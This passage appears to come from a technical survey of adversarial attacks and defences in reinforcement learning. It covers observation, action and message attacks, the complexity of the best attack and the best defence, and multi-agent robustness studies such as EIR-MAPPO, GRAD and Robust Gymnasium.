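If the victim has memory, a false observation can affect many later actions. McMahan and colleagues model this by including the victim's memory in the attacker's state. This memory contains the false observation after an observation attack, but after an action attack it contains the action the victim chose, not the one the environment received.

Observation and action attacks are not interchangeable when the number of attacked steps is limited. Suppose a delivery robot remembers which corridors are blocked. A single false image of a closed door may make it take a longer route for the rest of the day. If an attacker instead overrides one action to turn the robot away from the door, the robot still remembers that the door is open and can turn back at the next step. The action attacker might have to override a hundred commands to cause the same detour. With no limit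 on overrides, the action attacker could reproduce the observation attack exactly by running a copy of the victim with the false memory and making the robot take the actions that the copy chooses.

Altering actions can also mislead a robot with memory about its position, if it tracks that position by counting its own moves. When the attacker reverses one move, the robot's estimate is off by two steps until it sees a landmark. A robot that observes its true position at every step does not have this problem.

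### What retraining changes

The set A_adv(s, π) depends on the victim's policy, so retraining the victim changes which actions an observation attacker can induce. A policy that responds less to changes in its observations gives the attacker fewer actions to choose from. The admissible set of an attacker on the motor link usually depends on the hardware and the attacker's access, which retraining does not affect.

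In the three-state environment, the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under the strongest observation attack. An attacker who picks every action can also reduce its reward to zero, so the two attacks do equal damage to this fixed policy. If the agent retrains, it can earn 50 against the observation attacker by switching to the coin toss, but no policy earns anything against the action attacker.

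Retraining does not always favour the agent under observation attack, though. An agent whose actions are attacked still sees the true state and can plan for it alone, while an agent that cannot trust its observations must choose a single response to cover every state it might be in. Of the eight deterministic policies in the three-state environment, six earn nothing under the strongest attack. Always taking action 2 earns about 33 from every state, and always taking action 1 earns nothing from one state. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that deterministic policies are not always enough under observation attacks.

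### Finding the best attack

McMahan and colleagues prove that when the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whichever of the state, observation, action and reward it can alter. Zhang and colleagues had already shown this for observation attacks. The more general construction splits each time step into four stages, one for each thing the attacker might alter.

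The attacker's state is whatever has happened so far in the step, such as the pair (s, o) when it may alter the observation. Its actions are the manipulations in the admissible set. Because each step now has four stages, the attacker's discount factor is γ^(1/4), or about 0.9975 when γ is 0.99.

The attacker can solve this problem with standard planning methods, or learn a solution by interacting with the victim. The computation time grows polynomially with the size of the original problem and of the victim's policy, as long as there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker doesn't change them. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions where the victim observes its own cell, the attacker considers at most 100 + 100² + 100² × 5 = 60,100 situations, not counting rewards. A computer can handle that many easily, but the result is less useful for video games, because an 84 × 84 pixel image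 has far too many possible values to list.

Dividing each step into the victim's choice and the environment's response also helps with some larger problems. In a linear environment, each probability is a weighted sum of known features, so an attacker can learn without listing every state. Zhang and colleagues combine the two stages in a single transition, which multiplies two such sums and makes the attacker's problem quadratic. Keeping the stages separate leaves the problem linear, provided the victim's policy and the environment are both linear.

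If the victim has memory, the attacker's problem is larger but is still an ordinary decision process. For example, a victim that remembers its last five observations, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 possible memories, and the attacker must account for all of them.

### Finding the best defence

The defender has to choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will respond with its best attack on that policy. McMahan and colleagues model this as a game in which the two sides take turns and the defender may not see the true state.

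Finding even an approximately optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists. The proof starts from a POMDP, in which an agent must act on incomplete observations. For each state s, McMahan and colleagues give the attacker an admissible set containing only o(s), the observation the agent would receive in the POMDP. The attacker therefore has no choice, and the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP, which is already NP-hard to find.

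The problem in this proof is therefore hard because information is missing, not because the opponent is clever. The proof also allows admissible sets that may exclude the true observation, whereas an l_infinity ball always includes it. The proof shows that no fast method is likely to work for every observation attack, but some restricted cases, such as very small ε, may be easier.

Without observation attacks, a defender who sees the full state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time if the rewards meet the same condition as before. This holds for tasks of unlimited length when the attacker only wants to hurt the victim. For attackers with other aims, McMahan and colleagues prove it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They consider only defence policies without memory, and say it is unclear whether policies with memory could guarantee more.

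Their method works backwards from the last step. If the attacker can alter only actions and wants to minimise the victim's reward, the value of state s at step h is

V_h(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(s, a) of { R(s, a†) + E_s′[V_{h+1}(s′)] }.

Suppose going left is worth 6, straight on 8 and right −10, and the attacker can shift a command to a neighbouring direction. Without an attack, the agent should go straight on. But the attacker can change "straight on" to "right", whereas it can only change "left" to "straight on", so the agent should command left, which guarantees at least 6. Choosing at random would not help, because this attacker sees the command before altering it.

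This method does not work when observations can be false, because the agent cannot solve each state separately. If the reading "cell 4" might come from cell 3, 4 or 5, the agent has to respond the same way in all three, and a change that helps in one cell may hurt in another.

The table summarises these results. The row for messages is an inference, since McMahan and colleagues do not treat messages separately.

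| Attack surface | Best attack on a fixed policy | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| State | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the victim sees the full state |
| Observation | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Action | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the victim sees the full state |
| Reward | Polynomial time with finitely many rewards | Polynomial time if the victim also sees the full state |
| Messages (inferred) | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

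Finding the best defence against message attacks is hard because agents need messages only when they cannot see the full state. Suppose a victim sees part of the state and its teammates have nothing useful to report. It can ignore every message, but it still has to solve a POMDP, so the general problem is NP-hard for any value of C. If the victim saw the full state, it could ignore its messages without losing reward, and message attacks would be harmless. AME is consistent with this result because it guarantees honest support for each action, not the best possible defence.

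### The grid experiment

McMahan and colleagues illustrate their methods on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava. The victim has 20 steps to travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. It earns 1 for each step that ends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best total without an attack is 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and bottom left, where it can make any change to the surface it controls.

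| Attack on the original policy | Total reward | Lava penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Observation | −100 | 5 |
| State | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −160 | 8 |

The penalty counts are derived from the totals. All three attacks stop the victim from reaching the goal. The action attack does more damage than the observation attack, as expected, because the action attacker can force any move, while the observation attacker can only cause moves that the policy would make for some observation. The state attack does the least damage, even though it moves the victim directly. McMahan and colleagues explain that it can put the victim in lava, but the victim leaves immediately because its observations and actions are intact.

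The defender knows which areas are unmonitored, and its new policy passes between them and still earns 3 under the strongest attack. The attacker never gets to act on this route, so it is safe against both false observations and altered actions. The defender also loses no reward by taking it, because it is as short as the original route. If the unmonitored areas blocked every route to the goal, the victim would have to cross one, and the best way across could depend on whether the attacker controlled the victim's sensors or its motors.

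## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to another?

Every observation attack on a policy without memory is equivalent to an action attack, but the reverse is not true. So in theory, an agent robust to any change in its actions should also withstand false observations, whereas an agent robust only to false observations may still fail when an attacker changes its actions. Training rarely makes an agent robust to every possible change, so researchers have to test how far its robustness extends.

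### A comparison of 13 disturbances

The largest study of this question is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025). They tested teams of agents on 18 tasks in four simulated environments. The teams controlled pairs of robot hands, swarms of small quadrotors, traffic lights and cars, or the solar inverters that regulate voltage in a power grid. The largest power grid had 38 agents.

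The teams learned with three standard algorithms: MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG; MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO; and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose members differ. None of the policies in the main comparison had a defence. They differed in their hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Changing one setting at a time gave 34 versions for each task, and each version had five training runs, for 3,060 runs in all.

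Each run went through 27 tests, for a total of 82,620 experiments. One test had no disturbance. Thirteen measured robustness, meaning the reward during a disturbance. The other 13 measured resilience, meaning the reward when the team started from a state the disturbance had caused and continued without it.

Twelve of the 13 disturbances affected observations or actions. Each of the six types in the table had a weak form that affected every agent and a stronger form that affected a single agent.

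| Channel | Random | Greedy | Learned | Every agent | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The reading that most changes the action distribution | An attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest estimated value, or the least likely one | An attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.2 |

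The action disturbances follow the takeover model. The thirteenth disturbance changed the environment, for instance by altering an object's mass. Li, Mao and colleagues tested it by running 50 episodes with randomly chosen changes and recording the worst result.

These sizes are hard to compare because a change of 0.1 in a sensor reading and the loss of a tenth of an agent's actions are different quantities. The "strong" disturbance of one agent can also be weak for the team as a whole. In the 38-agent grid, a takeover probability of 0.1 for every agent replaces 3.8 actions per step on average, while a probability of 0.2 for one agent replaces only 0.2. However, the paper's appendix gives a probability of 1, not 0.2, for the learned attack on a single agent's actions, which would mean complete control of that agent.

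### How the study measured transfer

Li, Mao and colleagues put the tasks on a common scale by subtracting each task's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the rewards under every pair of disturbances. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if the policies that do well under one disturbance also do well under the other.

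Suppose three policies have scaled rewards of −1, 0 and 1 under sensor noise. If their rewards under action noise are also −1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 1. If they are instead 1, −2 and 1, the correlation is 0, and the ranking under sensor noise does not predict the ranking under action noise.

Li, Mao and colleagues found that correlations between disturbances in different channels were significantly lower than correlations within a channel. They also found a significant difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. They tested both results with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of correlations with the spread within each group. A larger F statistic is stronger evidence that the groups differ. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published statistics.

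| Comparison | Measure | Published result | Variation explained by the grouping | F if each pair counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Robustness | F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < 0.001 | 11% | 4.7 |
| Channels | Resilience | F(2, 153) = 14.51, p < 0.001 | 16% | 7.1 |
| One agent or all | Robustness | F(1, 142) = 4.36, p < 0.05 | 3% | 2.1 |
| One agent or all | Resilience | F(1, 142) = 7.00, p < 0.05 | 5% | 3.5 |

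The paper describes the three channels as "uncorrelated", but these tests can show only that some correlations are lower than others. They would give the same result if correlations averaged 0.9 within a channel and 0.6 between channels.

The tests also seem to count each pair of disturbances twice. The figure 153 implies 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances form only 78 different pairs. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F statistics. The result for channels would still pass the usual 5% threshold, then about 3.1, but the result for one agent against all would fall below its threshold of about 4.0. Even these corrected values are approximate, because each disturbance appears in many pairs, so the correlations are not independent.

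Differences in severity may explain part of the result for channels. A policy that never learned its task will do badly under all 13 disturbances, and this alone makes the rewards correlate. Li, Mao and colleagues found that policies that performed well under ordinary conditions also tended to perform well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. If the action disturbances were more severe than the observation disturbances, that difference alone could make the correlation between them low.

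### Why the algorithms differed

The three algorithms were about equally robust overall, but MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations.

Li, Mao and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the exploration noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which exposes its policies to small action errors as they learn. MAPPO and HAPPO also start with very random behaviour, but their policies become more predictable as they improve, so they rarely experience a wrong action late in training. This explanation is plausible, because random action noise in training nearly tripled the Ant robot's reward under the strongest action attack in the single-agent tests of Nie and colleagues, although it did not help on HalfCheetah.

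Their explanation of the results for observation attacks is weaker. They credit the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, a network that sees information from the whole team during training. But MADDPG also has a centralised critic, so that cannot explain the difference.

### What the correlations leave out

To learn whether a defence carries over, researchers have to harden a policy against one attack and then test it against another. A low correlation between robustness to the two attacks among undefended policies does not show whether a defence would carry over, because one defence could still improve robustness to both.

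The hyperparameter results suggest that some improvements are general. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% on average and resilience by 60%. Leaky ReLU, an activation function that still responds to negative inputs, helped with both, as did a higher learning rate for the critic. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, a method designed to make multi-agent policies robust, by an average of 66%. These figures are averages over many disturbances, so a large gain in one channel could hide a small loss in another.

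None of the 13 disturbances specifically targets messages. Agents in the traffic tasks receive messages from their neighbours, but the study does not test an attacker who replaces only a few of them.

### From actions to observations and back

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, provide a more direct test. In a Byzantine failure, one member of a system may behave in any way at all, and the others do not know which member it is. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, trains a team to cope with one such agent:

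1. Half of the training episodes have no hostile agent. In the other half, an attacker takes over one randomly chosen agent for the whole episode.
2. Each agent uses its own history to estimate the probability that each teammate is hostile.
3. The agent's policy takes these estimates as input, so it can cooperate with teammates it trusts and guard against the others.
4. The attacker learns to reduce the team's reward, while the team learns to increase it.

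In a team of four, each agent is hostile in 12.5% of training episodes. If a teammate makes a move that is four times as likely from a hostile agent as from an honest one, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the teammate is hostile from 12.5% to 36%. A second such move raises it to 70%. At run time an agent doesn't know its teammates' policies, so a neural network approximates this calculation.

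Li, Guo and colleagues compared EIR-MAPPO with other methods on a two-agent matrix game, a food-collecting task and a StarCraft battle. The table describes how the agents behaved in StarCraft when a trained attacker controlled one of the team's four marines. "Kiting" means retreating so that the enemy chases instead of shooting, and "focused fire" means attacking one enemy at a time.

| Method | Disturbance during training | Behaviour with a hostile teammate |
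|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | None | Learns neither kiting nor focused fire |
| RMAAC | Small changes to observations | Learns neither kiting nor focused fire |
| M3DDPG | Small changes to every agent's actions | The attacker easily draws teammates away from the fight |
| EAR-MAPPO | One hostile agent, without estimates of who it is | Sometimes kites, but spreads its fire |
| EIR-MAPPO | One hostile agent, with estimates | Kites and focuses its fire |

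They also added l_infinity noise to one agent's observations, with ε set to 0.2, 0.5 or 1. RMAAC was trained to withstand this noise and did, but it failed against hostile actions. EIR-MAPPO withstood both, although it was not trained on false observations. Its reward, averaged over all the disturbances tested, was about 6% higher than the other methods' in the first two tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft.

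Robustness carried over from action attacks to observation attacks but not the reverse, as the theory predicts. Li, Guo and colleagues give the same explanation. Their training attacker could choose any action at every step, so it could cause everything a fooled teammate might do.

Li, Mao and colleagues cite this 2023 paper as showing that policies trained with EIR-MAPPO against action disturbances remained vulnerable to observation disturbances, but the paper reports that these policies stayed robust. It does support their broader claim that robustness may fail to carry over, though its example of this is RMAAC.

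The result from EIR-MAPPO may not extend to a single agent, which has no teammates to make up for its mistakes. After EIR-MAPPO's training, the attacked marine can still be fooled, but the other three have learned to win without its help. They can do this in the StarCraft battle because the enemy has only three marines.

### One agent or all of them

M3DDPG's failure shows that robustness can depend on how many agents an attack reaches. M3DDPG trains the team against small disturbances to every agent's action, but this did not prepare it for one agent whose actions were entirely hostile. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions and Li, Guo and colleagues had to adapt it to discrete ones. They also had to keep the training disturbances small, because larger ones prevented the team from learning to cooperate.

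*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers only observation attacks, so it cannot show whether robustness transfers between channels, but its theory suggests why the number of agents attacked matters. Its upper bound on the extra safety cost from an attack grows in proportion to ε and to the square of the number of agents attacked. Leaving out constants, changing one agent's observations by 0.2 contributes 1² × 0.2 = 0.2 to the bound, while changing five agents' observations by 0.1 contributes 5² × 0.1 = 2.5, more than twelve times as much.

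The same work shows that unattacked agents can often adjust their actions to cancel a small increase in safety cost. A team that has learned to compensate for one faulty member relies on the others working correctly. If every member is slightly wrong, none can reliably correct for the others, so the team needs policies that tolerate small errors instead.

### Disturbances that persist

Robustness can also fail to carry over between two attacks on the same channel. In most models of small perturbations, the attacker can push a reading up by ε at one step and down by ε at the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that real disturbances rarely reverse like this. Wind, for example, is likely to blow from a similar direction a moment later.

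They add a second limit. If p_t is the change to the observation or action at step t, a temporally coupled attack must satisfy both

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

In most of their tests, ε̄ is one fifth of ε. With ε = 0.15, the perturbation can change by only 0.03 per step, so the attacker needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the per-step limit has no effect.

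Every coupled attack is also allowed under the ordinary ε limit. A certificate for that limit therefore covers coupled attacks, and the strongest ordinary attack must do at least as much damage as the strongest coupled one. This guarantee does not extend to trained defences. Agents trained with the WocaR defence kept their balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones. A steady push in one direction can be harder to resist than alternating pushes. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the second limit on coupled attacks makes a damaging attack easier to find, because the attacker has fewer options to search.

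Liang and colleagues' own defence, GRAD, trains growing collections of agents and attackers against each other, much as Xue and colleagues do with message filters. Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five MuJoCo robots under attacks on observations, actions, the environment and several of these together. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods, with or without coupling.

These results show that one training method can work for several attack channels. They are weaker evidence that one trained policy can do so, because GRAD's training data depend on the attack. An agent trained against observation attacks learns from false observations, while an agent trained against action attacks sees the true state and has its actions altered. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the attacker can gain by changing its strategy, but the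 proof requires a fixed number of discrete actions and the robots in the tests have continuous ones.

### Testing several channels together

Researchers often design a defence for one kind of disturbance and evaluate it in their own environment, which may happen to suit it. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Robust Gymnasium* and offer a common set of more than 60 tasks. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment, alone or in combination, though not every task supports every kind of disturbance. The tester can also choose how often each disturbance occurs.

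The disturbances can be random or adversarial. In one adversarial option, a large language model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state for the agent to observe. This attack doesn't require gradients from the agent's network.

Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms and report that current methods often did worse than expected on difficult tasks, even when only one stage of the interaction was disturbed. Many agents may therefore have little robustness to carry over from one channel to another. The benchmark makes the missing experiments on observations and actions easier to run, since the same policy can be tested with both disturbances on the same task, but it has no separate disturbance for messages.

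### Small changes and replaced messages

None of these five studies tests one policy against both small l_p changes and arbitrary replacement of a few messages, and the closest results don't show whether robustness to the first carries over to the second. The adversarially trained agents in the AME experiments failed, but they had been trained against large message changes, not small l_p ones. Diffusion-generated images defeated agents hardened against small l_p changes, but those images reached the agents through their own cameras, not through messages.

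The design of each defence suggests what such a test would find. Suppose an AME agent has nine teammates and chooses its action by a vote over all 36 pairs of their messages, and an attacker shifts every number in all nine messages by 0.01. Every pair then contains altered messages, so the certificate no longer applies. If the vote without the attack would be 19 for north and 17 for east, changing two votes would reverse the decision. Whether the attacker can change them depends on how sensitive the policy is to small changes in the messages, which AME's training does not control.

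AME might still help against small changes to every message, although it wasn't designed to. Small changes do more damage when they add up over many inputs, and each AME vote depends on only two messages instead of nine. With 20 numbers per message, the attacker can influence a vote through 40 numbers, compared with 180 if the policy read every message at once.

An agent trained with a smoothness penalty has the opposite weakness, because replacing a message can change it far more than the training covered. The agent may also read all nine messages together, without a vote to limit the false one's influence. It might withstand some replacements if it gives each message little weight, but the penalty does not specifically encourage this.
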